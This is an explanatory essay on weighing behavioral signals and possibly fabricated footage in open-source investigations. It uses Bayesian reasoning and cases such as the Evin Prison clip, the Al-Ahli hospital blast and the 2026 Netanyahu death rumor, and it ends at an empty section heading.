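# The reliability of indirect behavioral evidence in open-source investigations when footage cannot be trusted

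## Inferring an event from how people behave around it

An open-source investigation (OSINT) relies on publicly or commercially available information, such as social media posts, satellite pictures, company registers and flight-tracking sites. Journalists, human rights groups, courts and intelligence services all run such investigations. Many depend on primary media, meaning photographs, video or audio that purport to record the disputed event. When no such recording exists, or nobody can establish whether it is genuine, investigators sometimes use behavioral signals instead. A behavioral signal is an observed action, or failure to act, by a person or institution that someone uses as evidence of an event they did not observe.

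Suppose a rumor spreads on a Monday that the governor of a small island province has had a disabling stroke. The only primary media is a blurred clip of a stretcher going through the gate of the governor's residence, and it may be fabricated. Over the next few days, the governor's office cancels a speech planned for Thursday, the deputy chairs the budget meeting, and the official aircraft stays on the ground. People outside the residence, who haven't seen a stroke themselves, need to decide how much these three behavioral signals should change their belief that one occurred.

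Records of people's movements are often borderline cases of open-source information, so the definition matters. The US intelligence community limits OSINT to intelligence "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information" (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*). The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual for investigators of international crimes from OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center, counts information as open if any member of the public can observe, buy or request it without special legal status or unauthorized access. A paid database qualifies if anyone may subscribe, but a service sold only to police or licensed private investigators does not, and neither does asking another internet user for information. The manual treats hacked or leaked records that someone has posted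 online as technically open, but warns that law and ethics may still restrict their use. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) sets a narrower rule for reporters. It requires information to be public by design or available through legal means, and it rules out hacking by journalists, however important the story.

### Institutions and faces

Commentators on a rumor like this one often draw conclusions from how individuals behave, as well as from an organization's actions, such as cancelling a speech. They might point out that the spokesperson looked away at the podium or that the deputy seemed nervous. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment for decades and found it unreliable.

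In the usual lie-detection experiment, students make true or deliberately false statements on video, for example about their attitudes or something they witnessed, and other participants judge which statements are lies (Hartwig and Bond, *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, 2011). Bond and DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who worked in real time with no special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Their ability to detect lies is statistically real, and moderately large compared with the differences between judges, but it is close to useless for deciding a single case.

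Looking for a gifted observer does not help either. Bond and DePaulo later examined individual scores, and according to Science News' *Lie defectives*, the best performer reached about 75%, no higher than the top score expected if that many people had all guessed. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

Observers may judge deception poorly because they attend to the wrong cues or because there are few good cues. Hartwig and Bond tested both explanations in four meta-analyses and mainly found support for the second, so teaching people what to look for offers little. Similarly, of 158 behavioral cues that psychologists have examined, most had no relation to lying, and the rest were in general only weakly related to it. Hartwig and Bond also found a correlation of 0.59 between judging a speaker deceptive and finding the speaker incompetent, so an official who is merely tired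 or badly briefed may seem to be lying. Yet people everywhere think that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous, as Levine (2018) points out, so some will always be receptive to a confident reading of a politician's face.

These experiments mostly concern strangers and short statements, so they don't show whether a reporter who has covered the same governor for ten years could notice something a student would miss. They also don't apply directly to flights, meetings and orders. Unlike a facial expression, these require several people to act, and their actions leave records that others can check, such as a flight plan or a published agenda. Such records help establish that an action took place, but they are much weaker evidence of the reason for it. A governor may cancel a speech because of a storm, an illness or a dispute with the host.

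### How far one signal should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what the investigator has to estimate. The starting point is the base rate: how often the kind of event in question happens, before anyone considers the evidence of the case. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. In odds form the rule is a single multiplication:

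odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), and the probability of "not H" given E is P(E|not H) × P(not H) / P(E). Dividing one expression by the other cancels P(E) and leaves the formula above.

In an invented example, one in a hundred rumors that a governor is incapacitated is true, so the odds before any evidence are 1 to 99. The governor's office cancels a speech in 90% of the weeks when the governor is incapacitated and in 9% of the weeks when the governor is well. A cancellation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the odds to 10 to 99. The probability that the rumor is true is then 10/109, or about 9%.

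Counting cases shows why the figure is much lower than many people expect. Among 1,000 such rumors, 10 are true and 990 are false. Speeches are cancelled in 9 of the true cases and about 89 of the false ones, so only 9 of roughly 98 cancellations involve a real stroke. The common mistake is to treat the 90% chance of a cancellation given a stroke as the chance of a stroke given a cancellation.

The result depends as much on the base rate as on the signal, and the base rate is often less certain. The same cancelled speech raises the probability that a rumor is true to 53% if one such rumor in ten is true, but only to 1% if one in a thousand is. To estimate the base rate, an investigator has to decide whether to count all past rumors about the health of governors, only those about governors over seventy, or only those that began with a named source. There is no formula for this choice, and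 two careful investigators may choose differently.

Bond and DePaulo's measured figures allow the same calculation for demeanor. Their judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, so a verdict of "lying" has a likelihood ratio of 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. If a spokesperson denies the stroke and an observer is sure that the denial is a lie, odds of 1 to 99 become 1.2 to 99, which is still about 1%. It would take thirteen independent verdicts to match one cancelled speech, and verdicts from thirteen people watching the same nervous spokesperson are far from independent.

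### Adding a second signal

Suppose the aircraft also stays on the ground in 90% of weeks with a stroke and 9% of weeks without one. If the two signals are independent, their ratios multiply, so odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99 after the cancelled speech and 100 to 99 after the grounded aircraft, or about 50%. Independent here means that a cancelled speech makes a grounded aircraft no more likely, both among the true rumors and among the false ones.

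That condition can easily fail. If the governor was going to fly to the speech, cancelling it would ground the aircraft whether or not there was a stroke. Given the cancellation, the grounding would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of a stroke would remain at 9%. Real cases often lie between these extremes. If, once the cancellation is known, the grounding is three times as probable with a stroke as without one, the odds become 30 to 99 and the probability about 23%. Signals that share a cause or source in this way are called dependent signals, and their combined likelihood ratio is less than the product of their individual ratios.

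In its 2026 guide to weighing online traces, Indicator, a publication for digital investigators, advises grouping traces by the decision that created them and counting each decision once. If fifteen websites share an IP address, a mail server and a name server, the investigator may have found only one choice of hosting company. The guide also suggests asking whether the traces could have diverged if the hypothesis were wrong, because their agreement adds no support if they could not.

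Asking whether people would have acted the same way if the rumor were false can reveal dependence that grouping signals by decision misses. Suppose a trade delegation postpones its visit to the island and a bank delays signing a loan, each because its staff read the rumor online. The two organizations decided separately, but both would have done the same if the rumor were false. Indicator's rule of thumb that three independent indicators beat twelve dependent ones also depends on how strong the indicators are. Three independent signals with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each combine to only about 1.7, which is much weaker evidence than one signal with a ratio of 10.

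### Oddities that someone went looking for

People who hear a rumor start searching, and they report what looks strange. The investigator is therefore examining signals that someone picked because they looked odd or fit the story. So far the investigator has not accounted for this selection effect, having looked at the speech and the aircraft as if they were the only things to see.

Suppose that outsiders can watch forty routines in the governor's office, and that each has a 9% chance of looking odd in an ordinary week, independently of the others. The chance that at least one looks odd is 1 − 0.91⁴⁰, or about 98%, and on average between three and four will. Investigators are then almost certain to find something strange whether or not the governor is ill, so the likelihood ratio for finding something strange cannot exceed about 1.02. The ratio of 10 for the cancelled speech assumed that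 the investigator had chosen that signal beforehand. If the investigator picked the speech because it was the strangest of the forty routines, that ratio no longer applies, and the calculation should also include the thirty-odd routines that carried on as usual.

Investigators' expectations partly determine which signals they pick out, without their noticing. In "Hypotheses on Misperception" (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people fit incoming information to the theories they already hold, and that those theories also govern what they notice. Keren Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states judge their adversaries' intentions, argues that personal biases and organizational interests shape which indicators observers treat as credible. She therefore predicts that political leaders and their own intelligence services will watch different indicators. One defense is to write down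 which signals would matter before looking for them, and to check how often each appears in weeks when nothing is wrong.

A list of that kind also shows which expected signals are missing. A missing signal is evidence too, and its likelihood ratio works the same way. In the invented numbers, the speech goes ahead in 10% of the weeks with a stroke and in 91% of the weeks without one. The ratio is 0.11, which lowers the probability of a stroke from 1% to about 1 in 900. An absence is stronger evidence when the event would have been more likely to produce the signal. A leaked hospital record might appear in only one genuine case out of twenty, so its absence is very weak evidence.

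The strength of this evidence also depends on whether the investigator would have heard about a cancellation. If outsiders hear of only half of all cancellations, hearing of none has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.955, or about 0.58, which is far weaker evidence than seeing the speech take place.

If cancelling a speech makes it more likely that the speaker had a stroke, giving the speech must make it less likely. People who spread rumors often ignore this. A commentator who would have taken a cancellation as proof of the stroke, and who then takes the speech as proof of a cover-up, holds a theory that neither outcome could have counted against.

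### Signals and indices

The arithmetic above leaves out the possibility that the governor's office is trying to mislead, and cover-ups do happen. Jervis's book *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) studies how states form beliefs about one another when each has reason to deceive. He separated two kinds of evidence, both covered by the wider term "behavioral signal". A signal is a statement or action whose meaning rests on an understanding between sender and receiver, such as a press release that the governor is resting comfortably. Anyone can send one, truthfully or not. An index is a statement or action that observers believe to be tied to the fact itself, so that an actor could not easily produce it if the fact were otherwise. If the office flies in a stroke specialist from the mainland at two in the morning, that looks like an index.

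Jervis took the distinction between signals and indices partly from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described everyday life as a stage performance, and partly from Thomas Schelling's work on threats and bargaining. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), describes indices as too costly to fake, or too integral to an actor's make-up, and equates signals and indices with what later scholars call "cheap talk" and "costly signals". In terms of Bayes' rule, cheap talk has a likelihood ratio near 1 because honest and dishonest actors are about equally likely to engage in it, while an index has a high ratio because a dishonest actor is unlikely to produce it.

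Not everyone accepts that cost alone explains how signals work. Stacie Goddard and Ronald Krebs, in an essay for Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), stress Jervis's view that signals are conventional and carry the meaning the parties have given them. During the Cold War, governments read the dispersal of strategic bombers as a step toward nuclear war, even though the United States also had missiles and submarines and the move had little military importance. Jervis suggested that Washington could just as well announce that flying a mushroom-cloud flag over a missile base meant it was taking a crisis very seriously. Parties can also detach a meaning they have attached to an action. Jervis called these processes decoupling and coupling, and Goddard and Krebs note that he applied the terms to indices as well.

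The disagreement matters to investigators because an expensive or dramatic action may still be a message meant for an audience. Some of the best evidence comes from behavior that takes no special effort and is not intended to communicate anything. Biologists call this a cue, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of an injured deer, whose limp lets a wolf see that it will be easy prey. The grounded aircraft is also a cue, as long as nobody in the governor's office thinks about who might be tracking it.

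Suppose the office learns that hobbyists follow the aircraft online, and staff start sending it up empty in four out of five of the stroke weeks when it would have stood idle. The aircraft is then on the ground in 18% of weeks with a stroke, against 9% without one, and the likelihood ratio of a grounding falls from 10 to 2. A flight loses even more of its value as evidence. Seeing the aircraft fly used to cut the odds of a stroke to about a ninth of what they were, but the likelihood ratio is now 0.82/0.91, or 0.9, so a flight offers almost no reassurance to anyone who knows about the empty flights.

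Deception can also create a false alarm. A planted signal is behavior that someone stages, or a record that someone falsifies, to mislead observers. If a hostile party forges cancellation notices until 45% of false rumors come with one, the ratio of a notice also drops from 10 to 2. The forger raises the denominator, whereas the empty flights lowered the numerator. Donath (2011) argues in *Signals, cues and meaning* that a signal stays reliable only while faking it takes too many resources, and that too much deception makes it meaningless.

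Indicator describes a case from late May 2026 in which a copy of the website of the Israeli newspaper Haaretz appeared at haaretz24[.]com with an invented story about Ukrainian gold. The copy was probably part of Doppelganger, a long-running Russian disinformation effort. Investigators often look up the domain registration of a site they distrust, and the registration for this one listed Leonid Nevzlin, a real shareholder in Haaretz. Whoever entered his name seems to have expected readers who would check the registration but not know that registrars do not verify the names in it.

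The forgery took a few keystrokes. Other indices remain more reliable after the observed party learns of them, because faking them convincingly is expensive or requires nearly doing the thing itself. A government can announce a mobilization at no cost, but to make its barracks, railways and fuel depots look mobilized it has to move a good part of an army. An empty flight falls between the two, since it uses some fuel and leaves a crew who know that the cabin was empty.

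## How much a video still proves

The calculations about the governor left out the blurred clip of a stretcher because someone may have fabricated it. That possibility limits how much the clip can prove, and Bayes' rule gives the limit.

Let f be the probability that a convincing fake would circulate although the event never happened. In the likelihood ratio of a convincing video, the numerator is the probability that one circulates if the event happened, which cannot exceed 1. The denominator is at least f, since a fake is one way for a video to appear when nothing has happened (an old recording with a new caption is another). Therefore:

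likelihood ratio of a video ≤ 1/f

If f is 0.01, the ratio can be as high as 100, but if f is 0.5, it cannot exceed 2. Both values of f are invented. If the odds that the governor had a stroke start at 1 to 99, a video could raise the probability to about 50% when f is 0.01, but only to about 2% when f is 0.5. With the higher f, the video would be weaker evidence than the cancelled speech.

Better video generators raise f, but f also depends on whether anyone wants to fake the event. Few people would bother to invent a burst pipe in a particular village school, so a video of one remains good evidence. People have more reason to fake events in a war. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) reports that supporters of Israel shared synthetic videos of pro-Israel protests in Tehran during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

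A traceable origin lowers f. Suppose f is 0.5, but only one fake in fifty comes with a named person who says they filmed it, hands over the original file and can show where they stood. The probability of a fake with such an origin is then 0.01, and the limit returns to 100. The actual ratio will be lower, because many genuine videos also lack a traceable origin. If a real stroke would produce a traceable video 30% of the time, the ratio is 30.

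Several recordings of one event can also lower f, provided that they come from different people. Poynter (2026) describes how journalists at the Minnesota Star Tribune used the audio spike from each gunshot to synchronize bystander videos of two fatal shootings by federal officers in Minneapolis. The videos, shot from different angles, contradicted officials' accounts once they were lined up. To fake such a set, someone would have to make several videos consistent in timing and position, then get them posted by people with no visible connection to one another.

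Footage from an interested party can still be useful evidence. After a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, President Trump said Iran was responsible. Iran's Mehr News Agency then released a video of a missile hitting the naval base next door. Sky News' *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike* (2026) identified the location and reported that the missile appeared to be an American Tomahawk. Mehr had an obvious motive to blame the United States, so its video needed outside checking more than a bystander's would have.

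### A real event and a genuine recording of it

On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran. A six-second clip that looked like security camera footage showed the entrance gate blowing apart. Israel's foreign minister shared it, and the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used it and later deleted it, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025). DW matched the clip to a photograph from 2023 with the same missing tiles and bare winter shrubs, but pictures taken at the prison after the attack show the shrubs in full leaf. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought someone had probably fed the old photograph to an AI video generator, although heavy compression made the clip hard to analyze.

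The clip's origin revealed more than its content. Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), in *We Say You Want a Revolution*, traced it to a network of more than 50 inauthentic accounts on X. One account posted it at 12:05 p.m. Tehran time, during the strikes and a minute before the first apparently authentic video of the aftermath that the researchers could find. By 12:36 the network was urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates, and assuring them that the area was safe. The researchers inferred from the timing that the operators knew of the attack beforehand. They judged the evidence to be most consistent with an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, having run the network.

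Anyone who concluded from this fake clip that Israel had bombed Evin was right. Such a fake was far more likely to appear at noon on 23 June if the prison was being bombed than if it wasn't, so even a fabricated video could be strong evidence of the strike. But it was worthless as evidence of how the strike went. The clip showed a neat hit on a gate, whereas Iranian authorities reported 80 deaths, and Alimardani and Gregory cite reports of casualties among prisoners, visiting relatives and nearby residents.

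The investigator therefore has two questions to answer, whether the event happened and whether the recording is genuine. They came apart again over a strike on Tajrish, a busy district of northern Tehran, on 15 June. Nobody disputed the strike. On 3 July Iranian media broadcast 12 seconds of what looked like traffic-camera footage, in which one blast hits a building and another, about a second later, throws cars into the air. (WITNESS, a human rights organization that works with video, dates the clip's circulation to 15 June, but Sinaiee (2025), in *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll*, and The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025) both put its release in July.)

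Investigators who located the buildings and compared the scene with other footage judged the clip genuine. BBC Persian's *What do we see in the new video of the Israeli attack* (2025) explains that its journalists checked the clip against images taken just after the attack and during repairs some days later. The Iranian fact-checking site Factnameh also judged it genuine. But WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a panel of forensic specialists, ran detection software and found signs of generative AI. Its experts also noticed local blurring and motorcycles that moved oddly in the blast. Farid and BBC Verify found no conclusive sign of fakery. The clip was a recording of a screen and had no metadata, so there was little to test.

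The BBC's comparison is good evidence that the clip shows the right place and the right damage. It is weaker evidence that nobody altered the clip, because pictures of the damage had been public for more than two weeks and a forger could have copied them. A match with unpublished pictures would be stronger evidence. Any alteration would matter because people drew further conclusions from the clip's details. For example, a munitions expert told the BBC that the second projectile had probably been aimed at a building and missed.

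In the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, staff at WITNESS conclude from these cases that matching a video to a real place makes the event plausible but does not make the footage authentic, since a fake can copy real landmarks. Investigators have long assumed that a video they can locate is more likely to be real, and this still holds for some kinds of deception. Footage of another city with a false caption will almost never match the streets of Tajrish, so a match is strong evidence against that kind of fake. But a clip generated from a photograph of Evin's gate will match the gate almost as well as a real recording would, so the likelihood ratio in that case is close to 1.

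WITNESS accepts that current generators still struggle to reproduce a real location in consistent detail, and does not yet consider fully convincing fakes that can be matched to a real place a widespread threat. Small alterations to real footage are easier to make. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* describes a frame from a real video that someone had sharpened with AI. The software turned part of a boot into something like a jagged rock and left a kneeling officer without visible hands. Although the event and the original recording were real, the sharpened image was not reliable evidence of who was holding what.

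### Al-Ahli: authentic clips and the wrong rocket

Genuine footage can also mislead. At 6:59 p.m. on 17 October 2023, a munition exploded in the grounds of Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City, where displaced families were sheltering. Gaza's health ministry blamed Israel and reported 471 deaths, while Israel blamed a misfired rocket from Islamic Jihad, a Palestinian armed group. The director of al-Shifa Hospital, which received the victims, put the deaths closer to 250, and Human Rights Watch (2023) could not corroborate the ministry's figure.

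Major newsrooms made their first mistakes before they had analyzed any video. Several led with the ministry's claim of an Israeli strike. The New York Times later wrote in an editors' note that it had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas, which governs Gaza. The BBC apologized for a correspondent who had speculated on air that it was hard to see what the explosion could be other than an Israeli strike, and Le Monde admitted that it had not been cautious enough.

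Visual investigators then turned to a live Al Jazeera broadcast that showed a projectile climbing over the dark skyline and bursting, followed seconds later by an explosion on the ground. On 21 October the Associated Press concluded that a rocket from Gaza had probably broken up in the air and fallen on the hospital. AP had shown its analysis to half a dozen experts, who all agreed. Israeli and American officials cited the same clip.

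The clip was authentic but had nothing to do with the hospital. A single camera shows the direction of a light in the sky but not its distance. Within hours of AP's publication, an open-source analyst pointed to footage from another camera, in the Israeli town of Bat Yam, 62 kilometers from the hospital. With two lines of sight, investigators could work out where the projectile had been. It had taken off in Israel and burst about two miles from the hospital, according to a New York Times estimate reported by The Daily Beast. Human Rights Watch later said it was probably an Israeli interceptor hitting a rocket over Israeli territory. CNN credits two researchers posting on X as the first to trace the launch to Israel.

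The experts' verdicts were dependent signals, since all of them rested on the same misleading picture.

AP and CNN both withdrew the clip and kept their conclusion. Biesecker, in *New AP analysis of last month's deadly Gaza hospital explosion*, lists AP's remaining evidence: videos of at least 17 rockets leaving Gaza in the hospital's direction shortly before the blast, a large orange fireball, modest structural damage and no big crater. The conclusion may well survive on that evidence, but confidence in it should have fallen, because AP's first analysis relied heavily on the clip and an investigator who drops a supporting item has to remove its likelihood ratio from the calculation. One of the remaining videos was also doubtful, since Le Monde had found that it showed a different explosion, more than 20 seconds before the hospital blast.

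Human Rights Watch published the fullest account of the physical evidence in November 2023. Its investigators used photographs to measure a crater about 90 centimeters long, 60 wide and 30 to 40 deep, which is too small for a large bomb dropped from an aircraft. A video filmed 160 meters away recorded the sound of a munition with a motor. The fireball and the burned cars suggested leftover rocket fuel. The organization concluded that a rocket of the kind Palestinian armed groups commonly use had apparently hit the hospital grounds, and that a large air-dropped bomb was "highly unlikely". It could not visit the site, identify the munition or establish who had fired it, and it called for further investigation. A barrage of rockets had left Gaza 43 seconds before the explosion from a point five kilometers southwest of the hospital, but the videos did not show whether they flew over it.

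Other professionals reached different conclusions. JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes* (2023) summarizes work for Britain's Channel 4 by the research groups Earshot and Forensic Architecture and the Palestinian rights organization al-Haq. The three groups concluded from the sound that the missile came from east of the hospital, and from the crater that it came from the northeast. An acoustics expert CNN consulted thought the recording could not reveal a direction. In February 2024 Forensic Architecture published a reconstruction that tracked each rocket in the last barrage, and argued that every one had burned all its fuel in flight. If so, none of them could have caused the fireball in the way Human Rights Watch and AP's experts described. The weapons experts AFP interviewed in the first days for *Uncertainty still surrounds Gaza hospital strike* (2023) did not definitively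 rule out any scenario.

Part of the case against an Israeli strike rests on behavioral evidence, the failure to show any munition fragments. A witness told Human Rights Watch that Interior Ministry employees had collected all the shrapnel. A Hamas official promised to show the remnants, but another later said that the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water", although substantial parts of a munition usually survive. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence argued that militants would almost certainly have publicized Israeli debris if they had any. This inference is reasonable because the people who held the fragments had much to gain from showing them if they were Israeli. War may have delayed them, but Hamas officials still held press conferences.

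The evidence against a large bomb is thus much firmer than the evidence for any particular rocket, and the origin of the munition remains in dispute. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*, published in September 2026, treats the episode as a fundamental challenge to the discipline's credibility. Readers had come to expect incontrovertible results from visual investigations, but the investigators contradicted one another.

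### How well people and software spot fakes

People are about as bad at recognizing synthetic media as they are at recognizing lies. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) pooled 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56% overall and 57% for video. The video result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing. Most of the fakes in those experiments were cruder than what anyone can make now.

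Deepfake detection software does well on its developers' test sets but worse on what people actually post. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) gathered real and fake material that circulated online in 2024. Open-source video detectors scored 50% lower on a standard measure of telling the two apart than they had on older test sets. Commercial products did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Both fakes and detectors have changed since, so these results are a poor guide to how well current tools work on new videos.

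Detectors also disagree. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani organization, tested a video it judged to be AI-generated, which showed a protester shooting at police. Six detectors on one platform gave probabilities from 58.8% to 100% that the video was synthetic, while a commercial detector gave 17%. Alimardani and Gregory point out that a score such as 73% means little to users who don't know how reliable the tool is or whether it tests for the technique the forger used. Most tools also work badly on low-quality social media copies, and war footage usually arrives in that form.

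To use a detector properly, an investigator needs its error rates on both fake and genuine footage of the relevant kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of real videos. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 (0.9/0.2) in favor of the video being genuine. Where f is 0.5, a pass raises the limit on what the video can prove from 2 to 9, which is useful but far from conclusive.

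False alarms on real footage matter just as much. The same detector would flag 100 of every 1,000 genuine clips from a war as fake. Somebody who wants to dismiss a massacre can run the available footage through it and publish only the flagged clips.

### Calling real footage fake

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fabricated. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* through five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians, then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. The false claim raised support for the politician when participants read about the scandal in a written report, but had little effect when they saw it on video.

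That result suggests that people still trusted video more than text. But the study appeared online in early 2024, before realistic generated video with matching sound was widely available, so video's advantage may have shrunk since. The experiments also tested a bare denial, while denials now often come with technical-looking proof.

anlen and Alimardani (2026), in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, document two examples from March 2026. After a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran, an X user posted colored "heatmaps" to show that a photojournalist's pictures were AI-generated. Specialists who examined the heatmaps thought that they were themselves fabricated. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position. In the other case, an account calling itself a research institute claimed that a New York Times photograph of a Tehran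 crowd was manufactured. It had run its forensic test on a screenshot of an Instagram post, where compression produces irregularities whether or not the picture is real. The thread drew more than 600,000 views. That month people also disputed videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as proof that he was alive.

Officials make such claims too. When a video appeared of police beating people in Noida, India, the local police said that it seemed to be altered or AI-generated and from somewhere else. The Indian news site Scroll matched the scene to a street in Noida and found eyewitnesses who confirmed what the video showed. The location match refuted the claim that the video came from somewhere else, but the eyewitnesses were needed to answer the claim that it was fabricated.

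These are cases that fact-checkers caught, so they cannot show how often the tactic is used or works. They do help with weighing a denial. Anyone can say "AI made this," whether or not it is true, so the claim deserves weight only if it comes with something that would be hard to produce for a genuine video, such as the older photograph from which someone made the Evin clip.

### What a signature can establish

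Detection looks for signs of forgery in a finished file, while provenance systems record where the file came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record of how it made or changed the file. It also computes a short digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the content afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches.

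A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular key signed this record and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the scene was real or the caption is true. If someone had filmed the Tajrish clip off a monitor with a C2PA camera, the signature would have been valid whether or not the clip was genuine. A signature would not have prevented the Al-Ahli error either, because Al Jazeera's footage really was live video of the Gaza skyline.

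A missing signature means very little as long as most genuine footage has none, and screenshots and many platforms strip the records from files that do. A watermark such as Google's SynthID, which marks the output of Google's own AI tools, is strong evidence that AI produced or edited the content, but its absence doesn't show that a video is genuine, because the video may come from another generator.

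Signatures are most useful for lowering f where an organization controls the whole path from camera to publication. anlen and Alimardani note that adoption remains limited and suggest that photo agencies could start by requiring credentials. The Niloofar Square photographer answered the accusation against him by posting his original and edited pictures side by side; a signed editing history would have let strangers check that comparison. The same kind of record could endanger a resident filming from a window in Tehran if it named them. Alimardani and Gregory therefore want provenance tools to record how people and AI made a video without tying it to anyone's identity.

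## The rumor of Netanyahu's death, March 2026

The rumor that Benjamin Netanyahu was dead began with behavioral signals, and people turned to his videos only later. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran was firing missiles at Israel in return. Between 9 and 17 March, the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times across six social media platforms, according to Tuquero's chronology for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (2026). Netanyahu was alive throughout, and Axios' *Inside Bibi's pivotal White House meeting with Trump* (2026) describes a 90-minute conversation he had with Trump that July.

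### Nine days of evidence

Rumors of his death had circulated since at least 1 March. On 9 March Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a longer circumstantial case. The Financial Express' *Iranian news agency claims Netanyahu is dead or wounded* reproduces its list of "indicators":

- No new video of Netanyahu had appeared on his channel for nearly three days, although one to three a day had been usual.
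- Hebrew-language media had reported tighter security around his home, particularly against drones.
- The US envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had called off a visit to Israel due on 10 March.
- The French presidency had published an account of a call between Netanyahu and President Macron without giving its date.

Tasnim also repeated a claim by Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector, that Iran had bombed Netanyahu's hideout and killed his brother. No evidence supported it. The Jerusalem Post had covered the undated call on 5 March, so its approximate date was known. The gap in the videos was real, but it ended that evening, when Netanyahu visited the Health Ministry's operations center and the government posted his remarks on YouTube. The next day he toured the port of Ashdod with the transport minister, according to Black Dot Research's *Has Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu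 passed away?* (2026).

The envoys' visit really was off, and neither government said why. The Jerusalem Post reported the news alongside a disagreement between the allies over Israel's strikes on Iranian oil facilities on 7 March, the extent of which had surprised US officials. An Israeli official said the visit had been postponed, according to JNS. On 10 March Witkoff told CNBC that he would probably travel to Israel the following week to coordinate war plans (Holland, 2026, *Trump envoy Witkoff says he will probably travel to Israel next week*).

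On 11 March an X user asked why Netanyahu was absent from "the Israeli Defense Minister's meeting", in a post that drew 486,800 views. Even Tuquero's chronology calls this a military cabinet meeting, but Berman's *Defense minister* (2026) describes a situational assessment that Defense Minister Israel Katz held with the army's General Staff. Apart from Katz, every attendee named in Ynet News' *Katz* was an army officer or a defense ministry official. JNS's *Katz* (2026) shows that Katz had held the same kind of session four days earlier. Netanyahu was absent, but people had misunderstood what kind of meeting it was. By 18 March the story had grown to fourteen missed security cabinet meetings in a row. International Business Times put that figure in the headline of *Is Benjamin Netanyahu Alive?* (2026) while admitting that it could not verify it.

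On 12 March an aide interrupted a Sky News interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say that the president wanted him right away. Bessent left for the White House Situation Room at 10:22 a.m. and resumed the interview at 12:07 p.m. The New Republic's *Trump Summons Bessent in Middle of Live Interview* described him as "flustered", and social media accounts called him "noticeably shaken". One post sharing the clip with the words "Netanyahu is dead" drew 8.3 million views. Bessent told the interviewer that Trump was in great spirits and that the campaign was well ahead of schedule.

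Netanyahu gave his first press conference of the war that night. In a blurred frame from it, his right hand seemed to have six fingers. Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, attributed the extra finger to a trick of light on his palm, and Lead Stories also found a shadow there. The full recording shows five fingers on each hand. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, explains that people who shared the frame took the six fingers to mean that the video was AI-generated, and took that to mean that Netanyahu was dead. Even if the video had been AI-generated, it would have been weak evidence of his death, because a living prime minister who wanted to hide his location might also have used AI to alter a video.

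At least two other items were fabrications. A video posted on 11 March showed a man resembling Netanyahu lying on rubble, but two of the rescue workers merged into each other and another vanished. On 13 March, an X account called "The Kremlin", which had no connection to the Russian government, posted what looked like a screenshot of a statement from the prime minister's office. It called the rumors "UNCONFIRMED" and added, "Efforts are underway to establish contact."

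The account said that the office had deleted the statement, which would explain why nobody could find it. But the screenshot showed 105,000 views, and a post seen that widely would normally survive in many different screenshots. Tuquero found only one version, and no news organization had reported the statement. By the following day, people were treating the supposed deletion as evidence in itself. In *Where is Netanyahu?*, Prabal (2026) reports that people were asking why the office had removed the post, although the office had never done so.

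### What the true signals were worth

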